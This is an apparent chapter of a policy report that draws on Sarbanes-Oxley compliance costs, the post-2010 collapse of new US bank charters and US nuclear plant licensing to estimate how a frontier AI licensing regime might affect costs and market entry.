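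But the smallest companies were exempt. After 2002, regulatory costs jumped relative to profits for companies with floats between $75 million and $700 million, which were too large to be exempt but too small to spread the cost widely. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic also found that, across the US economy, mid-sized firms devote the largest share of their labour to compliance. Exemptions for small firms and economies of scale for large ones would produce this pattern. It could also come partly from how they measured compliance, because a small firm that pays an outside accountant has few compliance employees to count.

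For AI, this means a size exemption may only move the barrier to a later stage. A start-up could enter easily and then face the full cost of a licence when it begins to threaten the largest developers.

### How much of the fall in new listings did regulation cause?

Many people blamed Sarbanes-Oxley for a collapse in initial public offerings (IPOs), companies' first sales of shares on the stock market. In *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*, Gao, Ritter and Zhu counted an average of 310 a year in the United States in 1980–2000 and only 99 a year in 2001–2012. Among firms with annual sales below $50 million, the average fell from 165 to 28. Ritter's 2017 update put the overall average for 2001–2016 at 108.

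Gao, Ritter and Zhu think that small firms stopped listing mainly because they could earn more by selling themselves to larger companies. A larger company can bring a new product to market faster and spread its costs over many products. The timing supports this explanation, because both trends began before the Act passed in 2002. Small firms' profitability had been declining since the early 1980s, and investors in start-ups sold a growing share of them to other companies throughout the 1990s. IPOs also became rarer in Europe, where the yearly average on the four largest countries' main markets fell from 79 in 1995–2000 to 41 in 2001–2009.

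They also tested the Act's effect more directly. When they added $650,000 a year in compliance costs back to the earnings of each small public company, only 4–5% of the loss-making ones became profitable. They then analysed quarterly IPO numbers from 1975 to 2011, controlling for stock prices and economic growth, and found a gradual decline over the whole period but almost no additional drop between mid-2002 and the end of 2007, when the Act burdened small firms most. Small-company IPOs also did not recover after the SEC relaxed the rules in 2007.

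This argument is good evidence against blaming the Act, but it supports their own explanation less well. A gradual decline would fit any cause that grew steadily, and they acknowledge that most of their evidence is indirect. One rival hypothesis in *The Puzzle of Disappearing IPOs* (2020) is that companies need more confidentiality now that more of their value lies in intangible assets. If so, disclosure rules could have become more costly even if the rules stayed the same.

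Ewens and colleagues studied 21,066 venture-backed American start-ups. In their draft, a start-up's average chance of going public in a given year after 2000 was 0.95%, and without Sarbanes-Oxley it would have been 0.96%. The difference is small because 82% of these start-ups would have been small enough for the Section 404 exemption. Removing all the costs they measured at the three thresholds would have raised the chance to 1.4%. According to Columbia Business School, where two of the three economists work, regulatory costs account for only 7.3% of the decline in IPOs.

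That percentage is small because it compares the effect with a huge historical decline. In the draft, removing the costs raises the number of venture-backed IPOs from about 50 a year to 71, an increase of 41%. The 41% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to introduce a new rule, who needs to know how much it will reduce entry. It is still not an estimate of lost companies, because a start-up that doesn't list can stay private or be sold.

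Companies can also respond to a costly rule by leaving the stock market. Ewens and colleagues analysed 674 cases in which American companies went private between 1995 and 2017, and found no sign that higher regulatory costs made this more likely. They describe the evidence from earlier studies of Sarbanes-Oxley and going private as mixed. Gao, Ritter and Zhu found that only 0.6% of newly listed companies went private as independent firms within three years, and that this share did not rise after the Act.

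Ewens and colleagues suggest that companies stay listed because they have already paid for much of their compliance. A listed company can't recover what it spent on setting up its control system by leaving the market, but a private company can still avoid that expense by never listing. A licence with high set-up costs could similarly keep new developers out without driving existing ones away. A government that looked only for AI companies closing down would miss most of this effect.

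### From company accounts to AI models

A company can keep selling its products while an auditor examines its accounts, even if the auditor finds a weakness, but a licence applicant has to wait for a decision and may be refused. In the earlier example of a developer with a $1 billion model, delay and the risk of refusal made up $200 million of the $250 million cost of a licence. Section 404 has no counterpart to that $200 million, so we can use these studies to estimate only the cost of producing evidence and paying someone to check it.

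They also concern firms much smaller than the leading AI developers. The highest threshold that Ewens and colleagues studied is $700 million, and their estimate for the median company applies to a float of $102 million. The relation between cost and size may not hold for companies worth far more. The 4.3% figure is more informative about a small developer that a licensing rule might eventually cover, but even then the cost of testing a model may have little in common with the cost of checking a company's accounts.

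The estimates are also net of benefits that an AI developer might not get. Shareholders gain directly when a company's accounts become more reliable, which reduces the net cost of Section 404. Tests for dangerous capabilities mainly protect the public, so a developer's net cost would be higher even if the gross cost were the same.

The evidence on avoidance probably applies best to AI licensing. A developer could plan a training run just below the threshold in *Certified Safe*, as companies kept their floats just below $75 million. If the developer settles for a less capable and less dangerous model, the threshold has partly achieved its purpose, although users also lose the benefits of a more capable one. But if better methods give the smaller run the same dangerous abilities, the developer escapes the rule and licensing becomes less effective.

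Researchers couldn't easily use such clustering to estimate the cost of an AI licence, because only a handful of developers train frontier models. Ewens and colleagues had thousands of companies to compare. They also say that clustering can't predict the cost of a completely new kind of rule, because there is no behaviour to observe yet.

The rival explanation for the fall in IPOs also matters for AI. Large AI companies already have the computing power and customers that small developers lack, which would lead many small developers to sell to them even without licensing. A rise in these sales after licensing begins would therefore not by itself show that licensing was the cause. Licensing could still add to them, since start-ups would have another reason to sell to a company that knows how to get models approved.

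## Entry records: the collapse of new US bank charters after 2010

A bank charter resembles the licence a frontier AI developer would need much more than Section 404 does, because a bank can't open until regulators agree. Governments also count the charters they grant, so there is a long record of how many new banks entered the market each year.

### What a new bank needs

A charter is permission to operate as a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) grants national charters, and each state grants its own. Most new banks also need deposit insurance, the government's guarantee that customers will get their money back if the bank fails. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) decides which banks get it, so most new banks need approval from two authorities.

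Filing fees are tiny compared with the capital a new bank needs. The median state application fee was $3,000 as of 2010, according to *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014). The median legal minimum for capital, the money owners put into the bank, was $1.5 million, and the typical new bank started with about $7.5 million.

A bank keeps its capital to absorb losses and can invest it in the meantime, so the owners don't spend it as they would a fee. It costs them only the extra return they could have earned by using the money elsewhere. If they put in $20 million and it earns three percentage points less than it would have elsewhere, they lose $600,000 a year, or 200 times the median filing fee.

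Regulators often ask for more capital than the law requires. Industry advisers told Seay and Mangulabnan (2026) that founders could start a bank with as little as $10 million before the 2008 financial crisis, but regulators later wanted at least $20 million in most cases. BankMiami's founders quickly raised most of their $32.5 million target, then stalled for six months before they could finish, according to American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* Founders must also recruit directors with banking experience, and the advisers complained that the agencies explain little about why applications fail.

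The FDIC also requires a new bank to follow its approved business plan for a set period, which the agency extended from three years to seven in 2009. New banks are financially fragile, so some extra supervision makes sense. But Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2022) found in *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status* that after three years a typical new bank's finances look much like an older bank's. They concluded that a three-year period, which the FDIC had by then restored, was probably about right.

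### From 130 a year to almost none

Adams and Gramlich counted an average of more than 130 new banks a year between 1976 and 2009, and four in total between 2010 and 2015. Their counts exclude new subsidiaries of existing banks. They cite McCord and Prescott, who found that this lack of new banks was the main reason the total number of American banks fell.

Tighter regulation, a weak economy and near-zero interest rates all arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell from a before-and-after comparison which of them kept new banks out. Many people blamed regulation. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the crisis, became law in July 2010, less than a year after the FDIC lengthened its start-up period.

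Low interest rates are especially hard on new banks. A bank earns much of its income from the gap between what it charges borrowers and what it pays depositors, and this gap tends to narrow when rates are close to zero. Unlike an established bank, a new bank has no older loans made at higher rates. Adams and Gramlich found that new banks' interest margins had a correlation of 0.92 with the Federal Reserve's main interest rate from 1984 to 2013, compared with 0.65 for small established banks.

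They also found that established banks had nearly stopped expanding into new areas. The FDIC's rules for new banks can't explain that, although rules that apply to every bank could. If compliance had become much more expensive, one might expect banks' non-interest costs to have risen relative to their assets, but they didn't rise noticeably. This evidence is rather weak because it comes from banks that were already open, so we can learn little from it about the founders who gave up.

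### Predicting entry without the new rules

To separate these causes, Adams and Gramlich modelled the decision to open a bank in each of about 3,100 counties in each year. In simplified form, someone opens a bank in a county if

local demand + effect of interest rates + effect of credit risk + effect of regulation + chance > 0

where the left-hand side stands for expected profit. Local demand depends on things like population and income. Regulation enters as a series of switches, one for each major law, and each switch is off before the law and on afterwards. The last one turns on in 2010. Adams and Gramlich used records from 1999 to 2013 to estimate how much each factor mattered.

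The model fits 2006, the last year before the crisis, fairly well, predicting 136 new banks when the true number was 145. Adams and Gramlich then gave it the economic conditions of 2013 but left the 2010 switch off, as if there had been no new rules. The prediction fell to 34. The weak economy and low interest rates alone would have caused a fall of (136 − 34) / 136, or 75%. The estimate using records going back to 1976 was 76%.

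With the healthy economy of 2006 and the 2010 switch on, the model predicts only nine new banks, a fall of 94%. The 25% left over from the first calculation is therefore not the share of the fall that regulation caused. The 75% and the 94% add up to more than 100% because many founders had more than one reason to stay out. A founder who would have given up over low interest rates alone, and also over the rules alone, counts towards both. Roughly, the economy leaves 25% of founders and the switch leaves 6% of those, which is about two banks a year.

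The 94% doesn't measure the effect of regulation either, because the switch picks up anything that changed around 2010 and stayed that way, including investors' new fear of banks and any unusual effects of near-zero interest rates. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from 0% to 93% of the fall.

For AI licensing, this wide range matters more than the 75%. A government that introduced licensing now would do so during a boom in AI investment. It would need to know how much a rule reduces entry when conditions are otherwise good, and the banking data are compatible with almost any answer.

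Even the 75% depends on an assumption about interest rates. In the main model, halving the rate has the same effect whether it falls from 10% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, so the near-zero rates after 2008 explain much of the fall. When Adams and Gramlich assumed instead that every percentage point matters equally, economic conditions explained only 27–52% of the fall, results they treat as lower bounds.

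Another version of the analysis assumed that founders responded to the previous year's economic conditions. Under that assumption, the economy explained 13% of the fall in the longer data and none of it in the shorter data. Adams and Gramlich consider this version implausible, but a delayed response seems reasonable to measure because founders must commit many months before a bank opens.

### When interest rates rose again

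The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to more than 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, yet only nine new banks received charters in 2023, which suggests that low rates had not been the main obstacle. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) therefore looked for longer-lasting causes in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (a de novo bank is a newly chartered one). They cite Adams and Gramlich as attributing "as much as" 75–80% of the fall in new charters to the economy and interest rates, but Adams and Gramlich gave that figure as a minimum.

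They used annual national figures from 1960 to 2023 to estimate how the number of new banks varied with economic growth, interest rates, regulation, technology and population. Technology had the largest effect. With every factor at its long-run average, their model predicts 182 new banks a year. If investment in information technology is one standard deviation higher (a typical departure from its average), the prediction drops by 88.

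Their explanation is that technology helps established banks more than new ones. A bank once needed a branch and staff to serve a distant town, which gave local founders some protection. With online banking, an established bank can serve that town from its headquarters, and its name is already well known.

This is plausible, but 64 yearly observations are not many for separating several long trends. When Jones and colleagues included the share of customers who use digital banking, general technology investment no longer had a significant effect but digital banking did, which supports their explanation. However, the estimated effect of regulation was smaller when they measured technology by digital banking instead of technology investment, and larger when they used internet access.

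The model's main measures of regulation are the average capital of newly opened banks and the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. The model predicts 16 new banks for 2023. Lowering the page count by one standard deviation would add four to that prediction, and lowering average opening capital by one standard deviation would add seven.

The article's main text gives 13 extra banks a year for both changes together, but its conclusion gives "five to six". The first figure agrees with the rest of the calculations. Starting from the long-run average of 182, fewer pages add 42 banks and lower capital adds 82, increases of 23% and 45%. The effects multiply in this kind of model, so the combined increase is 1.23 × 1.45 − 1, or about 79%, and 79% of 16 is roughly 13. Five or six is 79% of seven, which is close to the average number of new banks a year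 in 2010–2024, so Jones and colleagues may have applied the percentage to that number instead.

In both cases, entry would rise by about four-fifths. Jones and colleagues rightly stress that this would not restore the 1960–2006 rate of 185 new banks a year. But as with stock market listings, the current number of entrants is a more useful comparison than a historical peak.

We shouldn't put much weight on the 79%, however, because neither measure of regulation is good. The Federal Register covers the whole economy, so a long rule about fishing increases the measured burden on banks. The page count also doesn't reflect what the rules contain. A rule that removes a requirement adds pages, and a short rule can be very expensive to obey. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Adams and Gramlich had considered counting pages of banking regulation and decided against it. The FDIC counted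 157 rules and programmes affecting community banks between 2008 and 2019, but this doesn't measure how costly they were.

Opening capital is more relevant, but it reflects founders' choices as well as regulators' demands. If only wealthy founders apply in difficult years, average capital will be high in those years even if the requirement hasn't changed. Lower requirements would also let some weaker banks open, and the cost of their failures would offset part of the gain.

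### How much was the regulator's attitude?

Neither study could measure how willing officials were to approve a new bank. Recent application counts provide a rough test. The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) lists one application for a national charter in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 22 in 2026 up to August 5. Technology and population don't change nearly fast enough to explain this jump.

Jonathan Gould, who runs the OCC under President Trump, attributes the collapse in new charters to a change in regulators' attitude. He says the law requires only that a new bank have a reasonable chance of success, but the agency had been refusing to tolerate any risk (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). He also said that for more than a decade regulators had signalled to founders that they "need not apply" (OCC, 2026). Carpenter's theory that regulators protect their reputations would predict this caution, since a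 failed bank is far more visible than one that never opened.

A regulator with that attitude hardly needs to refuse anyone. According to the OCC's figures, applications averaged 65 a year from 1990 to 2008, and approvals equalled 83% of applications. From 2011 to 2024, applications averaged 3.4 a year, and approvals equalled 52%. Because applications fell by 95%, studying only the refusals would miss most of the decline.

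Gould has an interest in this story, and he overstates it. According to Banking Dive, he said the OCC received between zero and two applications a year on average after 2008, but his agency's figures are higher and include 15 in 2020. Applications had also dropped from 138 in 1998 to 32 in 2002, long before the crisis or Dodd-Frank, so a hostile attitude after 2008 can't fully explain the low numbers.

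Congress also changed the law during the revival by passing the GENIUS Act in 2025. The act regulates stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a constant value against a currency such as the dollar. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives stablecoin issuers a new reason to seek federal approval. Of the 40 applications since January 2025, 23 involved digital assets, according to Orrick's *Comptroller Gould highlights digital asset efforts* (2026).

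If none of those 23 companies would have applied without the new law, that leaves 17 applications over about 19 months, or 11 a year. That is still three times the average for 2011–2024, but only a sixth of the average for 1990–2008. This calculation may understate the effect of the change of attitude, because some of the digital-asset companies probably responded to it too.

Many of the applicants wanted trust charters, which let a company hold assets for its customers but not take deposits or make loans. American Banker's *Gould says trust charters have long had nonfiduciary scope* traces these applications to a legal opinion that Gould wrote in 2021, when he was the OCC's chief lawyer. Yet the OCC received only 18 applications of all kinds from 2021 through 2024, the same number as in 2025 alone. The opinion seems to have made little difference until officials were willing to act on it.

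The number of banks that opened has risen much less. The table's 2024 and 2025 figures for openings are FDIC data reported by American Banker, and the 2026 figure comes from *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens* (Reosti, 2026).

| Year | Applications for national charters | Approvals of national charters | New banks opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 | 4 |
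| 2026 | 22 (to August 5) | 14 (to August 5) | 7 (to mid-September) |

The columns measure different things. The OCC's figures include trust companies but leave out state-chartered banks, while the FDIC counts insured banks whichever authority chartered them. Banks also open some time after approval, because founders still have to raise capital and hire staff. By August 2026, only one of the new full-service national banks had opened, and it was not a typical small newcomer. Erebor serves technology companies and wealthy clients and had $1.7 billion in assets within two months, according to BauerFinancial's *De Novo Banks Gain Momentum*.

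Ordinary community banks show modest signs of a revival. Seay and Mangulabnan reported eight applications for deposit insurance and four openings in the first half of 2026, against three openings in the whole of 2025. Since the start of 2025, the FDIC had also approved two banks with less than $20 million in capital, compared with one in the previous two years. The unwritten $20 million minimum was discretionary, so regulators could relax it without a new law. But two approvals are too few to show how many founders the minimum had kept out.

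Regulators' attitude therefore looks like a barrier, and probably a large one for companies with unfamiliar business models. The evidence that it kept out many traditional banks is much weaker. Jones and colleagues' model covers only traditional banks, so the surge in digital-asset applications doesn't contradict their view that technology is the main reason for the decline.

By November 18, 2026, the OCC had approved 28 applications in two years and had several dozen more to consider (Newsroom America, *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation*, 2026). But in August it rejected the Dutch online bank Bunq over "significant supervisory and compliance concerns" (Lucy, *OCC denies Bunq's 'insufficient' charter application*, 2026). Established banks' trade groups have urged the agency to slow down on trust charters, as Stigler's theory would predict, though they could also have honest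 worries about risk.

If officials can lower an entry barrier without a new law, they can also raise it again the same way. PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) warns that the backlog, a staff shortage and the 2028 election could shut out later applicants even if nobody announces a deadline. Meanwhile, companies with charters would be winning customers. In August the FDIC promised to give qualifying applicants a provisional answer within 120 days, which should reduce delay but doesn't help founders who never apply because they expect a refusal.

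An AI licence could raise the same problem. American developers already face unwritten rules about releases. Investors in a new laboratory would have to guess who will run the regulator when the laboratory's first model is ready, perhaps several years later. Officials would also have more discretion than bank regulators do, because there is no agreed list yet of what developers must show to prove a model is safe.

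## Construction-cost records: licensing and US nuclear power

An American utility that ordered a nuclear reactor in the 1960s or 1970s had to pay for most of the plant before it knew whether it could operate it, whereas someone who expected regulators to refuse a bank charter could give up before spending much money. The utilities' accounts therefore record what happens to a large project when the rules change halfway through, which a count of new banks doesn't show.

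The accounts are detailed, but nobody went on building reactors under the old rules, so there is no direct comparison.

### Permission to build, then permission to operate

A utility needed two licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced as regulator in 1975. To get a construction permit, the utility described the plant in a preliminary safety report but didn't have to finish the design. During construction, it submitted a final safety report and applied for an operating licence.

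If the regulator learnt of a new danger in the meantime, it could require changes before letting the plant operate. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) gives the example of a pipe that has to pass through a beam. At the design stage, an engineer only has to add a hole to the drawing. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut the hole and reinforce the beam. If the beam can't take a hole, engineers have to redesign the piping while other crews wait.

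Charles Komanoff, who published a detailed study of power plant costs in 1981, described crews disturbing connected systems as they removed finished work. Because nobody could predict what a plant would need, utilities often hired builders on "cost-plus" terms, paying whatever the work cost plus a fee, which gave the builders little reason to economise.

According to *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022), US nuclear regulators never rejected an application for a construction permit, and every unsuccessful application ended when the utility withdrew it. As with bank charters, a study of refusals would miss nearly all of the burden of licensing.

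### How building times and costs grew

According to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026), plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but 150 to 200 months was routine by the late 1970s. Economists usually compare plants by "overnight cost", which leaves out interest, as if construction took one night. In 2010 dollars, overnight cost rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants completed after 1979.

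The rules began to tighten around 1970. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC must write its own assessment of each reactor's environmental effects instead of relying on reports from utilities and other agencies. Licensing stopped for about 18 months while the AEC changed its procedures. Pielke cites a count of 88 reactors affected by the ruling during permitting, construction or licensing. The AEC also held long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, then applied new standards for them even to reactors already licensed.

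In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC paused licensing until February 1980 and, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, introduced hundreds of new requirements that also covered plants under construction.

Benson measured how long the regulator took to review each application and grouped the reactors by how far along they were when the Calvert Cliffs ruling was issued.

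| Status at the time of the ruling | Average review for a construction permit | Average review for an operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Licence already granted | 14 months | 21 months |
| Application under review | 40 months | 46 months |
| Not yet applied | 33 months | 82 months |

The ruling doesn't explain all of this, because reviews had been getting longer since the late 1960s. The 82 months also include construction time. Building continued during the operating review, so anything that slowed the builders lengthened the review as well. For example, the two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee have extremely long review times because their owner suspended construction after applying.

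The US nuclear industry's decline began before the Three Mile Island accident. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) notes that 40% of American cancellations came before the accident, and IFP dates the last new plant of that era to 1978. Regulation could still have contributed to the decline, contrary to what some commentators assume, because the rules had been tightening for most of a decade before the accident.

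### The case that regulation drove the cost

Komanoff counted the regulatory guides in which the AEC and NRC described acceptable ways to design and build a reactor. There were 21 in 1971 and 143 in 1978. He also cited an industry group's estimate that the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity, and tripled the design work.

The sevenfold growth in guides probably exaggerates the growth in requirements. Benson notes that the guides were not binding, that the AEC issued the first ones only in November 1970, and that many early ones may have explained existing rules. The industry's estimate is closer to what we want to know, though the industry had an interest in a high figure.

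Coal plants provide a rough comparison group, since utilities built them in the same years, with the same inflation and interest rates. Multinational Monitor (1986) cites a study in which a nuclear plant cost slightly more to build than a coal plant at the start of the 1970s and over 1.5 times as much by the end, even though the later coal plants included expensive pollution controls. Something specific to nuclear power therefore added roughly 50% to its cost relative to coal, which could have been regulation or the difficulty of building larger and more complicated reactors.

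The best-known evidence about changes during construction comes from a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and is summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Nordhaus, who argues for lighter nuclear regulation, also reports a smaller increase after Calvert Cliffs, of about 25% in cost and more than two years in building time.

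The 2.8 figure must partly reflect how the plants were grouped. Suppose two utilities start building in 1972. One manages the project well and finishes in 1978, while the other is still building in 1984. Only the slow plant was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, so it alone enters the "after" group, and it would probably have been expensive even without the accident.

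Even so, the timing of the new rules seems to have mattered a great deal. IFP reports an estimate that the safety changes after Three Mile Island added 10% to the labour costs and 15% to the material costs of a new plant. If that is roughly right, the requirements were affordable for someone designing a plant from scratch. But plants already under construction cost 180% more than their predecessors, and slow management and earlier rule changes can account for only some of the difference. Pielke also puts rule changes during construction first among his five causes and calls them the best documented.

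### Interest rates, demand and bad management

Utilities had ordered reactors because they expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly. When it didn't, many of them no longer needed the plants. Benson lists lower demand forecasts, high interest rates and construction costs far over budget among the reasons that utilities abandoned reactors they had already started. Weak demand could also raise costs, because a utility in no hurry might slow the work down while still paying its engineers and supervisors.

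Overnight costs exclude interest. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) put interest at about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would cost $1.5 billion in total at the earlier share and $2.9 billion at the later one.

High interest rates also make regulatory delay more expensive. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, use a simple formula:

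interest during construction = ½ × overnight cost × years of construction × interest rate

Because the utility borrows the money gradually, it pays interest on about half the plant's cost, on average, during construction. If a new rule adds two years to a $2 billion plant, the extra interest is $80 million at a rate of 4% and $240 million at 12%. The $160 million difference results from the rule and the higher interest rate together, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one of them.

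Many sites were also badly run. In a 1980 survey at 11 nuclear sites, workers reported losing about 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, and another eight to overcrowding and conflicts between crews. They lost only 2.6 hours waiting for inspections. They spent nearly six hours redoing work, some of it presumably because of new rules. Forsyth and colleagues cite an official study in which plants cost 35% less when the owner managed construction instead of hiring another firm to do it. Those owners may have been the most capable, so the arrangement itself may have saved less.

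Repeating a reactor design was not enough to make US nuclear plants cheaper. Eash-Gates and colleagues followed the four designs that utilities built most often and found that costs rose within all four, and that in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. This counts against the popular explanation that America built too many different designs to learn to build any of them cheaply. But two plants with the same reactor could still differ a lot in everything around it, partly because the rules had changed between them, so the finding is weaker evidence against standardising whole plants.

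### What the accounts show about the regulator's share

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to identify which expenses made US nuclear plants more costly to build. They took a government cost model of a typical plant, divided it into 61 accounts, and compared each account's cost in 1976 and 1987. They calculated each account's share of the rise by dividing its increase by the total increase.

Construction overheads, such as engineering, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72% of the cost increase. (Eash-Gates and colleagues call these "indirect costs", but they are not the indirect costs of regulation.) The cost of concrete, steel, equipment and the labour to install them rose much less.

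Pielke uses the 72% as evidence that changing rules drove up costs, but the accounts don't establish this, because they record a supervisor's salary the same way whether a new rule requires the supervision or the crew is badly organised. The engineers who maintained the cost model blamed the growing number of safety rules, constant design changes, inflexible quality checks, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. They didn't say how much each one mattered.

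To get closer to the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. They wrote its cost in terms of the volume of material, the price of that material, wages, and how much material a worker installs in an hour. When several of these changed at once, they used logarithms to divide the cost increase among them. Suppose the walls become twice as thick and each cubic metre takes 1.5 times as much labour. The labour cost triples, with thickness accounting for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the increase and slower work for the other 37%.

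From 1976 to 1987 the design of the building stayed the same, and the main cause of the cost increase was slower work. The rate at which workers installed steel fell by 40%, and the rate for concrete fell by 50%. Both fell much faster than in the rest of the construction industry, with an abrupt drop between 1979 and 1980.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then linked these changes to human causes, and attributed about 30% of the containment building's cost increase to safety staff interfering with work on site. IFP mistakenly applies this 30% to the cost of whole plants. The figure covers only the direct cost of one building, which was 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. It also covers the whole period to 2017, and 80% of the increase came after 1987, when the design changed.

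The 30% also depends on judgement, because nobody measured how much of the slowdown came from inspectors and how much from missing tools. Eash-Gates and colleagues assigned the causes from engineering knowledge and checked them against patents and published research. They counted some effects of safety rules, such as extra documentation, under research and development rather than regulation, so the true share for regulation could be well above 30%, even for this building.

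To find out who caused the overruns, Forsyth and colleagues compared two model plants entering service in 1987. The well-run plant had an overnight cost (which excludes interest) of $1.46 billion and took 72 months to build, while the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Including interest, the typical plant cost $1.31 billion more.

| Who caused it | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
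|---|---|---|
| Design and management team | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The 22.2% attributed to the regulator comes mainly from an assumption about rework. Forsyth and colleagues chose values for the competence of the designers and the subcontractors, then calculated how much rework each would cause. They attributed the remaining rework to the regulator because it often ordered design changes in that era, though they acknowledge that the designers were probably responsible for some of it. If the subcontractors are rated as average instead of above average, the regulator's figure falls to about 10% under the same equations.

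Both model plants also faced the same rules, so any cost that regulation added to both cancels out. The 22.2% is therefore not regulation's share of the growth since the 1960s, and that share could be much larger. The comparison does show how much depended on the builder. Under the same regulator, the well-run plant had an overnight cost 42% lower than the typical one. Some real projects also went well. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the accident, took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt.

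### France, South Korea and China

France, South Korea and China also license their reactors, but none of them had cost growth like America's. France built a series of similar reactors in the late 1970s and early 1980s, usually in 65 to 90 months each. Costs rose only modestly within the series, then jumped when the country moved to a more complicated design. The head of the French state utility recalled that when an engineer had a brilliant idea for an improvement, managers saved it for the next series. This avoided changes partway through a project, which are disruptive no matter who asks for them.

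South Korea's costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for its first commercial reactor to $1,690 for reactors begun in 1997, then rose to around $2,000. South Korea also settled on one design and built it repeatedly. In China, costs fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for an early plant with imported technology to about $1,300 for recent plants. Pielke cites research that attributes this drop mainly to replacing imported components with Chinese ones at about half the price, a change that has little to do with licensing.

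Some of these figures are doubtful. Koomey and colleagues say that the official French figures leave out €10 billion of construction-related costs, and that with full interest the total would be €106 billion instead of €73 billion. South Korea's figures come from its nuclear utility and have not been independently audited.

They also argue that, of the seven countries in the 2016 study, only South Korea's costs seem to have fallen in the modern era. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, likewise found that costs in seven countries stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. An American court ruling can't explain rising costs in Japan or West Germany. Safety standards may have tightened everywhere, or larger reactors may have been harder to build.

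The national comparison is good evidence that a country can license reactors without a tenfold rise in costs, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened in America under different rules. The French, South Korean and Chinese builders were state-owned and built one reactor after another, so they differed from American utilities in ownership, experience and financing as well as regulation.

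### Did closer scrutiny make reactors safer?

Members of the public and state governments could object at licensing hearings. *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (Cohen 1979) found that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs because regulators couldn't resolve certain issues. In a related article that Benson summarises, Cohen found that construction permits took about 11 months longer when someone objected over the risk of accidents, while purely procedural objections caused no measurable delay. This fits Carpenter's theory that a regulator waits longest when it is most uncertain, and suggests that much of the delay came from real questions about safety.

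Benson tested whether the extra time achieved anything, using the reports that utilities must file when something goes wrong, such as an unplanned shutdown or a failed safety system. He compared 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020, controlling for factors like age, size, the builders' experience and state politics.

Reactors whose operating-licence reviews took 1% longer filed about 0.4% fewer reports. The average operating-licence review became 3.9 times as long after Calvert Cliffs, an increase associated with 42% fewer reports (3.9^−0.4 ≈ 0.58). The result held under several changes to the method, including controls for construction cost and building time.

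Longer construction-permit reviews made no detectable difference. Neither did the number of documents state governments submitted, although reviews tended to be longer when states were more involved. Benson suggests that the operating review mattered because it dealt with how to run the particular plant. Construction permits mostly raised issues common to all reactors, and a fix made to every reactor wouldn't show up in a comparison between them.

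Benson doesn't claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. A cautious utility might have taken more time over its application and also run its plant more carefully. Most of the reports concern minor incidents, and we don't know whether fewer of them means a lower chance of a meltdown. Still, this is some evidence that part of the delay improved safety, so it would be wrong to count all of it as waste.

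### Why few new reactor designers got in

No American reactor began construction between the 1979 accident and 2009. When building resumed, at Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina, the utilities chose a new design from Westinghouse, which had been selling reactors for decades.

By then the government had replaced the two licences with a single licence to build and operate, for which a utility submitted a complete design. This should have removed the risk of having to change a plant after building it, but IFP argues that it backfired. Once the NRC had approved every detail, builders needed further approval to change any of them, and the new design turned out to need many changes on site. The NRC had also changed a major requirement in 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval, by demanding that the containment building withstand an aircraft strike.

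Vogtle's two reactors cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and the South Carolina utilities abandoned their reactors. Pielke cites a government report that attributes Vogtle's overruns to faulty components, late deliveries, unfinished engineering and inexperienced workers. An established supplier had this much trouble, so a start-up would probably have had more.

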